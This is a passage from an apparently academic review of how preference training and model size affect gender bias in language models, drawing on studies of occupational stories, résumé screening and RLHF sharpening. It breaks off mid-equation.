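Training can also change which gender a model favors. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked language models for stories about people in various jobs. GPT-2 XL, released before RLHF became common, gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. Ten recent models typically used a female protagonist in 65% to more than 80% of stories. Recent models also often prefer women when they assess job applicants.

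A shift like this is easy to mistake for a reversal with model size, where preference training lowers a bias score in small models and raises it in large ones. Newer models are often larger, so a difference between generations can look like an effect of size. But a shift toward women can happen within a single model, and it can raise or lower a bias score that ignores direction. If training takes a model from favoring men by six points to favoring women by two, the score falls from six to two. If the model started out even, the same eight-point shift raises the score from zero to eight.

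### One model at four stages of training

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* tracks the shift in one model, OLMo 3 7B, by comparing the base model with the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. Only DPO is preference training, since RLVR does not use human feedback.

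Each version wrote short life stories about invented workers in 15 occupations, including carpenter, engineer, teacher and nurse. The prompt specified the worker's occupation and whether they had a university education. Half of the 19,200 stories came from prompts that also specified the worker's gender, and half from prompts that left it to the model. A separate language model then labeled each main character's gender as male, female or unstated. When the prompt specified the gender, the label matched it in 90.5% of stories.

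When the prompt left gender open, the odds of a female character (the number of women for each man) rose at every stage:

| Version | Odds relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | × 2.31 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | × 1.20 |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | × 1.13 |

If the base model wrote equal numbers of women and men for an occupation, these odds imply 70% women after SFT, 73% after DPO and 76% after RLVR. The odds leave out stories with no clear gender, so they don't show whether training also made such stories more common.

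Most of the shift came with SFT. DPO raised the odds by only another 20%, and the intervals are wide and overlap, so it may have had no effect of its own. The SFT effect is uncertain too, because some of the difference between the base and SFT versions may come from their different prompts. The base model had not learned to follow instructions, so its prompt ended with the opening of a story for it to continue.

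The researchers looked for a cause in the SFT data, which contains about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses. Words for women, such as "she" and "mother", outnumbered words for men by 7.7%. That surplus is too small to explain why the odds more than doubled, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. However, the classifier that assigned a gender to each mention of an occupation was applied only to the user's side of the conversation. SFT trains a model to imitate the responses, which might link these jobs to women more often. The audit also did not cover the DPO data.

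The researchers compared the content and tone of stories whose prompts stated the worker's gender, which counts of female characters don't measure. The base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations depending on the stage. Stories about women became more varied by 0.27 standard deviations after SFT, but after DPO and RLVR their variety did not differ clearly from the base model's. In the final version, stories about women were about half a standard deviation less varied than stories about men. Stories about both genders became less positive in tone, though the drop was smaller for women.

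### More women, but the same order of occupations

The odds in the table come from a regression that, leaving out terms for education and for the randomness of the output, has the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{female})}{P(\text{male})} = a_{\text{stage}} + b_{\text{occupation}}$$

One number describes each training stage and another describes each occupation, so the formula assumes that training multiplies the odds by the same factor in every job. Some invented starting shares show what a factor of 3.14 does:

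| | Women before training | Women after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 70% | 88% |
| Artist | 40% | 68% |
| Carpenter | 10% | 26% |
| Gap between nurse and carpenter | 60 points | 62 points |

The average share of women rises from 40% to 61%, but the odds that a nurse is a woman remain 21 times the odds for a carpenter. A correlation with employment figures, such as the Winogender score, would barely change.

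The regression assumes that every occupation shifted equally, so it cannot show that OLMo 3 kept its occupations in the same order. The results for individual occupations are better evidence, and they show that male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to get a female character. Across all four versions, the odds of a female character were 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

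Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider set of models. They asked each model for 75 stories about each of 106 occupations and inferred the protagonist's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. They then ranked the occupations by the share of characters who were men and compared this ranking with US labor statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of occupations and −1 when they disagree on every pair. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to people's ratings than to the labor statistics. The ranking from Google's Gemma 2 2B, for example, had a tau of 0.74 with the ratings and 0.66 with the statistics.

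*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) had earlier found something similar using ambiguous pronouns. It reported that four models were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that fit the stereotype for a person's gender. Their choices were closer to people's perceptions than to official job statistics, and more extreme than either.

Chen and colleagues suggest that SFT and RLHF caused the increase in female characters, and they compare the ten models with GPT-2 XL. But GPT-2 XL is not the base version of any of the ten. It is also older and smaller, and its training text was different, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

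### Preferences between job applicants

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hire Me or Not?*, tested whether models also favor women in decisions. They introduced a woman and a man as neighbors and asked the model which skills, knowledge and abilities each of them had. They then asked whether each was qualified for a particular occupation, and finally which of the two was more qualified, with "unknown" as a third option. If the model had called both people unqualified but still picked one, the researchers counted this as bias toward that person's gender. For each occupation they computed

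$$\text{Bias}_{\text{diff}} = \text{bias}_f - \text{bias}_m$$

where the two terms are the shares of pairs with bias toward the woman and toward the man. They treat a difference of zero as fair.

GPT-3.5-turbo strongly favored women as politicians (0.84) and senators (0.82), but men as pilots (−0.66) and mechanics (−0.62). The newer GPT-4o-mini favored women in every occupation where the difference was sizable, including dentist (0.50), surgeon (0.32) and pilot (0.20). Llama2-70b-chat's scores were all close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.085. The score counts only cases where a model contradicted its own judgment of the candidates, so it does not measure how many women the model would hire. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for female politicians to RLHF, but they did not test the model's base version.

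Résumé studies are closer to actual hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave models pairs of applications that were identical except for a male or female name, and asked whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose to call only the man in 1,750 of 48,048 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points in men's favor. Of the twelve later models, ten favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

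Other studies also found that models favor women. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Women scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, although the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the advantage, while telling the models to ignore gender made little difference. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases, all favoring women, across six models and three tasks. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, review a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and rated women higher.

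Hoffstedde and colleagues mention as a possible explanation that RLHF overcorrects for biased training text, but they tested only finished models, as did the other résumé studies above. *Biases in the Blind Spot* points out that a clean test would compare a base model with its post-trained counterpart.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten base models with their post-trained versions. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, across 177 occupations, with each candidate's gender stated on the résumé. A regression estimated how much weight the models gave to gender and to each qualification. The weight on being a woman was 0.026 in the base models and 0.126 after post-training. When a man and a woman are otherwise identical candidates, this increase raises the probability of choosing the woman from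 50.6% to 53.2%.

That is almost a fivefold increase in the weight, but it overstates the change in how the models treat women relative to everything else. The base models chose almost at random, and post-training made them pay more attention to all the information on a résumé:

| | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 |
| Weight on one year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 |
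| Work experience worth as much as being a woman | 0.27 years | 0.32 years |

The preference for women grew by about 16% when measured in work experience, and by about 10% to 48% depending on which of the five qualifications in the regression is used as the measure. Post-training made the models' choices more favorable to women, but much of the increase in the raw weight comes from their choices becoming less random. The base models also favored women more in occupations where more women work, and post-training did not detectably change that pattern.

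Of the studies described here, only the one by Wang and colleagues and the one on OLMo 3 compare models with their own base versions. Wang and colleagues measure the effect of post-training as a whole, including SFT. The OLMo 3 study measures the effect of preference training separately, but only in stories written by one 7B model. There is therefore fairly good evidence that post-training can shift a model toward women, but little evidence that preference training in particular does so.

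### Differences between models and tasks

The direction of the bias can depend on what the researcher asks. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three questions about the same résumés. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man. They also mostly rated women as more qualified, but most offered women lower pay.

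Keita and colleagues also found lower salary estimates for women. They prepared male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five models judge them, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The two versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Some of the pay gap therefore comes from stereotyped descriptions rather than the applicant's stated gender.

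Models also differ on the same task. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten recent models to imagine the writer of short, childlike phrases about things like dolls and action figures. Fulgu and Capraro had earlier found that three GPT models assigned stereotypically masculine phrases to girls far more often than feminine phrases to boys. Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 showed the same asymmetry, though the result for Claude was not robust. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 showed the opposite asymmetry, and the other five showed no clear difference.

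GPT-5.5 was one of those five, but it showed a very large gender difference on another task. Bolzoni and Capraro asked whether it would be acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a seven-point scale of agreement, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.10 for a male victim and 1.04 for a female victim.

The preference for women is much smaller in more ordinary dilemmas. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) had seven models choose between a man's proposal and a woman's in situations at work, in families and elsewhere, and then swapped the genders. Every model chose the woman's proposal more often, in about 52% to 55% of cases.

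*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that reward models differ in which gender they prefer, so preference training may cause some of this variation. Differences in the base models and SFT data could also cause it, and none of these comparisons can separate the causes.

### Disagreement over the fair baseline

Whether a shift toward women is an improvement depends on the researcher's standard of fairness. One standard is equal shares of women and men, in line with the zero difference that Zhang and colleagues treat as fair. Another is labor statistics, which Chen and colleagues use alongside people's ratings. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* also compares its stories with US employment figures, but its researchers say that models need not match them. A third standard is neutral wording, where the model avoids assigning a gender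 unless the text gives one.

These baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same change. In the invented example above, training raised the share of women from 70% to 88% for nurses and from 10% to 26% for carpenters. In the US labor data behind WinoBias, 90% of nurses are women. Suppose that 4% of carpenters are:

| Baseline | Distance for nurses, in points | Distance for carpenters, in points |
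|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 → 38 (worse) | 40 → 24 (better) |
| Labor statistics | 20 → 2 (better) | 6 → 22 (worse) |

The model still gives every character a gender, so nothing has changed by the standard of neutral wording. The average over the two occupations is also uninformative. Each occupation has changed a great deal, but the average only goes from 30 to 31 points when measured against equal shares and from 13 to 12 when measured against labor statistics.

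Labor statistics are a reasonable baseline if stories should reflect the actual workforce, but they differ between countries and carry past inequality into new text. Equal shares of women and men avoid these problems but don't match the actual workforce. Neutral wording avoids unwarranted assumptions about gender, but it helps little when a user wants a story about a character with a name and a personality.

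In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) study the genders that models associate with places such as kitchens and garages. They argue that a model should reflect real distributions in descriptive tasks, which ask about facts, and stay neutral in normative tasks, which involve values. On this view, a model that estimates how many nurses are women should use labor statistics, while one that screens applicants for a nursing job should ignore them. Fiction is harder to classify, because a story can reflect the workforce but doesn't have to.

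Equal treatment has the strongest case in hiring, because the share of women in an occupation doesn't indicate which of two otherwise identical applicants is better. Gao and colleagues reject a systematic preference in either direction. There is little evidence, at least for the first stage of hiring, that a preference for women is needed to offset discrimination by human employers. In the meta-analysis of field experiments that Wang and colleagues use as their human benchmark, employers responded positively to women about 4% more often than to equally qualified men, although this average can hide discrimination against women in particular occupations.

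## How gender bias changes with model size, and what counts as a reversal

Large and small models can differ in gender bias before any preference training. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, give two reasons, which have opposite effects. Larger models fit their training text more closely, so they may pick up more of its stereotypes. They also learn more reliable rules for each task, so they have less need to use a stereotype as a shortcut. Bias can therefore rise with size on one test and fall on another. If a large chatbot scores worse than a small one, the difference may come from their base models rather than from preference training.

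### Size without preference training

DeepMind's Gopher family ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* measured how probable these models made male and female words after prompts such as "The nurse was a", and found no consistent relation between size and bias. Replacing "was" with "is" changed the trend, so a study that used only one wording could report a trend that another wording would not confirm. On Winogender, larger models more often identified the person a pronoun referred to, whether or not the pronoun matched the stereotype for the occupation. They still did considerably worse when it didn't match.

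In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) tested three families of masked language models, which learn to fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. They asked models from two of the families to choose "he" or "she" to fill the blank before phrases like "worked as a nurse", and the larger models favored the stereotyped pronoun more strongly. But on Winogender, the larger models in all three families seemed less biased, because they changed their answer less often when the pronoun changed.

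Sorting the Winogender errors by type makes the two results easier to reconcile. Tal and colleagues called an error stereotyped if the model misread a sentence whose pronoun went against the stereotype but correctly read the matching sentence whose pronoun fit it. Such errors made up 17% of all errors in the smallest DeBERTa model, 29% in the middle one and 41% in the largest. The share also rose with size in the RoBERTa family (from 11% to 21%) and the T5 family (from 9% to 16%).

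The share of errors that are stereotyped can grow even as their number falls. If the smallest DeBERTa model had made 100 errors and the largest 30, the number of stereotyped errors would have fallen from 17 to about 12. People affected by the errors would care most about the number, while the share is more informative about what causes the remaining errors. The share is also the less certain figure for large models, because with only 30 errors, one sentence changes it by about three percentage points.

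Ali and colleagues controlled the training text more closely. They trained BERT, another masked model, at four sizes from 11M to 110M, using Wikipedia, a large web crawl, or both. Every size was trained on the same text in the same order. They compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" for 28 occupations, after adjusting for each model's overall lean toward one pronoun. Stereotyping rose with size in the models trained on Wikipedia, seemed to fall in those trained on the web crawl, and showed no consistent trend in those trained on both. So even the direction of the size trend can depend on the training text. However, the trends were slight, and the models were small and trained briefly, for 8,000 steps.

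The same study found that negative associations can increase with model size while task errors decrease. Larger models completed sentences about 50 identity groups, such as Muslims and elderly people, with more negative words. But when the researchers trained the models further to detect toxic comments, the larger ones wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences that mentioned these groups. Neither result is specific to gender.

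Comparisons across model families are harder to interpret. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) ranked seven masked language models by how strongly they linked personality traits to a gender. The ranking matched their order by size, from 12M to 355M parameters, except for one swapped pair. But the two smallest models were both from the ALBERT family, which was unbiased at either size, so the pattern may reflect family as much as size. The researchers declined to conclude that size caused the bias.

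### Chatbots of different sizes from the same family

Bolzoni and Capraro found that newer models also differ a great deal between developers. Comparing sizes is therefore more informative within a single model family, though even there, bias rises with size in some results and falls in others.

Three studies found less bias in larger models. *GenderCARE* (2024) reports less gender bias in 13B models than in 7B ones, and its debiasing training also helped the larger models more. *HALF* (2025) found that Llama models tended toward neutral language about men and women, though the smaller versions still showed some bias. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) had models predict people's gender from information about their living conditions. Llama 3.1 8B had a bias score of 2.25 toward masculine predictions, compared with 1.65 for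 Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model is also a later release, so size may not be the only cause.

*Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024) compared models' verdicts on stories with male and female characters and found that larger models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B gave mismatched verdicts on 52 stories, and the 70B version did so on more than twice as many. Some of these mismatches may have nothing to do with gender. In a separate check, the researchers paraphrased stories and replaced the main character's name with another of the same gender, and the verdict changed for 23% of the stories about men and 16% of those about women.

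The widest comparison of sizes also found more stereotyping in larger models. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, tested 24 models from six families in 30 European languages. In English, they took sentences such as "I am emotional" and compared how probable the model made the versions ending in "he said" and "she said". They then computed

$$g_s = \frac{q_m}{q_f}$$

where $q_m$ is the average relative likelihood of the masculine version for sentences that express stereotypes about men, and $q_f$ is the same average for stereotypes about women. If a model gives the masculine version 0.60 in the first group and 0.50 in the second, the score is 1.2. A score of 1 means no stereotyping.

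The score rose with size in every model family that had more than one size. This may partly reflect the models' language ability, since they generally scored higher in languages they officially support. A small model that can barely write Irish may show no clear preference between a stereotyped Irish sentence and one that isn't. Better language ability would then raise the score even if the model's gender associations in its stronger languages stayed the same.

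### Defining a reversal

None of these trends shows what preference training does at each size. For that, a study needs a bias score $B$ for the same model before and after training. The effect of training on a model with $N$ parameters is

$$E(N) = B_{\text{after}}(N) - B_{\text{before}}(N)$$

A negative effect means that training reduced measured bias. A reversal with size requires $E(N)$ to be negative for small models and positive for large ones. The more common finding, that trained models score higher as they grow, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reversal, as these invented scores show:

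| | 1B | 10B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No reversal:** before training | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| After training | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| Effect | −10 | −12 | −10 |
| **Reversal:** before training | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| After training | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Effect | −10 | 0 | +10 |

In the first case, bias in the trained models triples from 1B to 100B, but training reduces bias at every size. In the second, larger trained models are less biased than smaller ones, but training doubles the bias of the largest. Someone who tested only the trained models would draw the wrong conclusion about training in both cases.

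An effect that shrinks from −10 to −2 as models grow has weakened but not reversed, because training still reduces bias in the large models. The distinction matters because a developer should change training that makes bias worse, whereas training that has stopped helping may only waste effort.

To count as a reversal, the effects also need to be larger than their margins of error. If each score has an independent margin of error of three points, the difference between a model's scores before and after training has a margin of about 4.2, so effects of −3 in a small model and +3 in a large one could both be noise. Testing a model on the same questions before and after training can narrow the margin. But the same test doesn't always work on both versions. For example, Anthropic's 2022 RLHF models rarely produced the gendered words that the company's original test counted.

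A reversal can also appear when training shifts models of every size in the same direction and by the same amount. If the bias score ignores direction, a shift toward women can lower the score in small models that started out favoring men and raise it in large models that started out even. This meets the definition of a reversal, but the difference between the base models causes it. A study therefore needs to report which gender each model favors as well as how strongly.

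### A student project that seems to show a reversal

In a Stanford student project, *Measuring and Reducing Bias in LLMs introduced by Reinforcement Learning*, Zalouk and Chen report that RLHF increased bias, and more so in larger models. They compared models with 125M, 1.3B and 7B parameters after supervised fine-tuning with the same models after reinforcement learning. The preference data came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, mainly about technical subjects, where users vote for the answers they find useful. Most of these users are men, and Zalouk and Chen wanted to know whether training a model on their votes would bias it in men's favor.

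One set of prompts consisted of WinoBias sentences about people in various occupations, with male or female pronouns. A classifier scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1, and the students recorded the highest score as well as the share of completions above 0.5. They also used HONEST, a test that measures how often a model completes a sentence about a group with a hurtful word. The scores before and after reinforcement learning were:

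| Score | GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-Neo 1.3B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum toxicity, male prompts | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.51 | 0.42 → 0.95 |
| Maximum toxicity, female prompts | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.89 |
| Female maximum minus male maximum | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.17 → 0.29 | −0.03 → −0.05 |
| Toxic completions, female prompts | 1.7% → 3.6% | 0.5% → 1.5% | 0% → 0.7% |
| Hurtful completions about women (HONEST) | 0.8% → 2.6% | 2.2% → 1.8% | 1.6% → 1.1% |

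The top row is consistent with a reversal. Maximum toxicity after male prompts fell in the smallest model (125M), rose slightly in the middle one and more than doubled in the largest. Zalouk and Chen, however, write that toxicity fell for male prompts and rose for female ones, increasingly so in larger models. Their scores show a fall for male prompts only at 125M.

Toxicity after male prompts is a poor measure of gender bias because it also rises when a model's output becomes more toxic about everyone. The difference in toxicity between female and male prompts is closer to what the project set out to measure. That difference widened in the two smaller models and stayed near zero in the largest, which does not support the idea that RLHF harms large models most. The HONEST scores for women show the opposite pattern to a reversal, rising in the smallest model and falling in the two larger ones.

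#### Why the maximum is fragile

After training, the 7B model's maximum score for male prompts was 0.95, but only 0.49% of its completions scored above 0.5. The reported percentages are consistent with 412 completions for each gender, which would make 0.49% two completions. Because a maximum depends on a single completion, one different completion could have made it much lower.

Suppose that a model writes something very toxic once in 500 completions. The probability that at least one such text turns up in a sample of 412 is

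$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{412} \approx 0.56$$

About half the time, two runs of the same model would then produce very different maximums, one close to 1 and the other far below it. A difference as large as the apparent effect of training at 7B could therefore arise without any training.

The share of toxic completions uses more of the data and gives a different result. For female prompts, it rose by 1.9 percentage points in the smallest model, 1.0 in the middle one and 0.7 in the largest. If there were 412 completions, those increases amount to eight, four and three texts. These counts are too small to establish a trend with size, but they are weak evidence against greater harm in larger models.

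#### Why the 7B model is not a clean comparison

Zalouk and Chen trained the two GPT-Neo models but lacked the resources to train LLaMA 7B, so they used a version that researchers at the AI company Hugging Face had already trained with RLHF on the same data. The 1.3B and 7B models therefore differ in model family, original training text and who chose the training settings, as well as in size. Any of these differences could account for a different result.

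Without LLaMA, only two model sizes remain. The male maximum fell by 0.09 in one and rose by 0.03 in the other, and a few unusual completions could easily produce changes that small. The reward model also changed with size, since the students built each one from the language model it would train. The 125M model barely improved its reward during training, so its scores may be weak evidence of what successful preference training does to a small model.

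### Other comparisons before and after training

Comparisons of the same models before and after training, at three or more sizes, are rare. The clearest for a gender score comes from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which compared base models with their RLHF-trained chat versions at four sizes. The researchers had each model continue the openings of Wikipedia articles about American actors and actresses, and scored the sentiment of the text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The base models were more positive about actresses, and the gap shrank at every size:

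| Model size | Gap before | Gap after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| 13B | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| 34B | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| 70B | 0.16 | 0.05 | −0.11 |

The improvement was greater in the two larger models, which is the opposite of what a reversal would require. It came from the text about men, with sentiment rising by 0.14 to 0.19 toward actors but only 0.02 to 0.14 toward actresses. Training made the models more positive in general and sentiment toward men started lower, so the result may have little to do with stereotypes. The comparison also includes the effect of SFT.

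The nearest thing to a reversal concerns transgender and nonbinary people. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, gave models openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and" and used a classifier to judge whether the continuation showed negative regard for the person. Their score is the percentage of negative texts about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people minus the percentage about people with a binary gender. They tested two families at two sizes each, with DPO applied either to the base model or after SFT:

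| Model | Base model | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the effects of DPO alone are −3.8, −3.4, −0.2 and +5.6 points. Size does not fully explain this apparent reversal, because the models come from two families, and the effects on Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B differ by more than three points even though the models are almost the same size. Within the Llama family, the increase at 13B is well outside the margin of error, while the change at 7B is close to zero. This is good evidence that DPO harmed the larger model, but no evidence that it helped the smaller one.

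When SFT came first, the gap never fell below that of the base model. The increase ranged from zero in Pythia 2.8B to 9.2 points in Llama 13B, where most of the increase was already present after SFT. The harm therefore grew with size across these four models without changing sign.

Ovalle and colleagues also tested DPO on 15,600 pairs of insulting sentences that differ only in the group they refer to, checking which sentence's probability the training had raised more. With DPO alone, the sentence about gender-diverse people had the larger increase in 83% of pairs for Llama 7B and 74% for Llama 13B, where 50% would mean equal treatment. By this measure, DPO harmed the smaller Llama model more, which is the opposite of the earlier test's result.

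Studies of instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow users' requests, show no clearer pattern. Rowe and colleagues compared base and tuned models at five sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Llama 3. Stereotyping rose with size in both base and tuned models. Post-training did not consistently lower it, and some tuned models scored higher than their base versions. *GG-BBQ* (2025), a German adaptation of the gender questions in BBQ, also found no general trend between base and tuned models, although one 13B model became more biased after tuning.

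The table also includes two studies whose main results are already familiar. Ganguli and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF at each model size and found that more RLHF reduced bias on the BBQ benchmark most in the largest models.

| Study | Models and sizes | Measure | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Llama 2: 7B, 13B, 34B, 70B | Sentiment gap between actresses and actors | Falls at every size |
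| Ganguli and colleagues | Anthropic models, several sizes | BBQ, all social groups | Falls, most in the largest |
| | | Winogender correlation | Almost none at any size |
| Li and colleagues | Pythia: 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B | Agreement with stereotypes about 24 groups | Rises at every size |
| Rowe and colleagues | Qwen 2.5: 0.5B to 14B; Llama 3: 1B, 3B, 8B | Preference for stereotyped sentences | Mixed |
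| Zalouk and Chen | GPT-Neo: 125M, 1.3B; LLaMA: 7B | Maximum toxicity, male prompts | Falls, then rises |
| | | Hurtful completions about women | Rises, then falls |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Pythia: 2.8B, 6.9B; Llama: 7B, 13B | Regard gap for gender-diverse people, DPO only | Falls in Pythia; flat, then rises in Llama |

None of these six studies shows training clearly reducing a gender bias score in small models and clearly raising the same score in large models from the same family. Ovalle and colleagues tested only two sizes per family. Of the others, only the Winogender test by Ganguli and colleagues isolates RLHF, covers gender alone and stays within one family, and RLHF had almost no effect on it, so there was little to reverse. There are probably other studies, and these six rarely measure the same thing.

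Even within a single model family, size may not be the only thing that varies. Li and colleagues used smaller training updates for their larger models, and their PPO learning rate was 200 times lower for Pythia 6.9B than for Pythia 1.4B. Smaller updates could make a large model look more resistant to change than it is. Their range of sizes is also narrow, partly because 1.4B was the smallest size at which base models reliably followed the required answer formats. Their results, and most of the others, would not show a reversal that began at around 50B.

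## First explanation: preference training makes answers less varied

On a gender test that Anthropic ran in 2022, RLHF models scored as more biased than the models they started from, and their scores appeared to rise with size. The researchers doubted size was the cause. They thought RLHF had made the models' answers less varied, that less varied answers raise this kind of score, and that the larger models had trained for longer. If they are right, preference training can appear to increase bias most in large models even when small and large models have learned the same things about women and men.

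### Anthropic's gender test

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used 76 occupations and 12 pairs of matched words, such as "mother" and "father" or "gal" and "guy". Because the RLHF models so rarely produced gendered words, the researchers used the reversed form of the test, with sentences like "For work, the lady is a", where "for work" makes an occupation the natural ending. With this wording, the larger models gave the 76 occupations a total probability of about 2% to 8%, with or without RLHF.

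The overall score is again a mean absolute log ratio. The log ratio for each occupation $o$ is first averaged over the 12 pairs of a female word $f$ and a male word $m$:

$$B_o = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{(f,m)}\log\frac{P(o\mid f)}{P(o\mid m)}$$

If a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.4% after "lady" and 0.1% after "gentleman", the log ratio for that pair is 1.39. Inconsistent associations cancel out. If a model links "lawyer" more with "boy" than with "girl", but more with "wife" than with "husband", its score for lawyers stays low and the margin of error grows.

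The researchers compared their RLHF models with context-distilled ones. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a particular prompt always came first. The researchers placed a prompt containing example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before a large number of texts, and recorded the next words to which a 52B model then gave high probability. They then trained models of every size to make the same predictions without the prompt. RLHF started from these context-distilled models, with no SFT on human-written answers in between, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLHF better than most.

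The RLHF models had higher bias scores and larger margins of error. Their scores for individual occupations correlated very strongly with those of the context-distilled models, so RLHF had mostly strengthened existing associations. The researchers do not report that RLHF lowered the score in small models, so the growth with size is not a reversal. But the same process could produce a reversal if combined with some real reduction in bias.

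### How low entropy raises the score

RLHF tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which lowers its entropy. Developers can get a similar effect from any language model by lowering the sampling temperature $T$, a setting that turns each probability $p_i$ into

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Below 1, likely words become likelier and unlikely words rarer. The logarithm of the ratio between two words is divided by $T$:

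$$\log\frac{p_a^{(T)}}{p_b^{(T)}} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

Here is what a temperature of 0.6 does to two occupations, with invented probabilities and only "she" and "he" as options:

| | "She" at T = 1 | "She" at T = 0.6 | Log ratio at T = 1 | Log ratio at T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| Engineer | 0.40 | 0.34 | −0.41 | −0.68 |

The mean absolute log ratio rises from 0.63 to 1.04, a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67, while the average share of women rises only from 55% to 57%. Sharpening therefore differs from the shift toward women in recent models, which would raise the share of women among both nurses and engineers.

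In Anthropic's test, the score scales only roughly as $1/T$, because the two probabilities in each ratio follow different words ("lady" and "gentleman") and have different denominators. The researchers checked the idea directly by running context-distilled models at a temperature of about 0.6, and the scores were very similar to those of the RLHF models.

The researchers used the same argument to explain why bias scores rose with model size. RLHF lowers entropy progressively, so a model trained for longer ends up with a lower effective temperature. They had trained their larger models for longer because training was more robust at that size. They concluded that this difference in training most likely caused the rise, rather than a more fundamental trend with size.

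The match at a temperature of 0.6 is weak evidence by itself, because some temperature below 1 would probably reproduce almost any increase in a single score. If the explanation is right, though, associations should also keep roughly the same order across occupations, and margins of error should grow along with the scores. The results fit both predictions. The claim about size has less support, because it is based on how the researchers trained the models rather than on a gender test of small and large models trained for equally long.

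### When RLHF sharpens a choice

At the optimum, as in the earlier nurse example, RLHF changes the ratio of "she" to "he" only if the reward model scores them differently. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, express this as a log ratio between two answers:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

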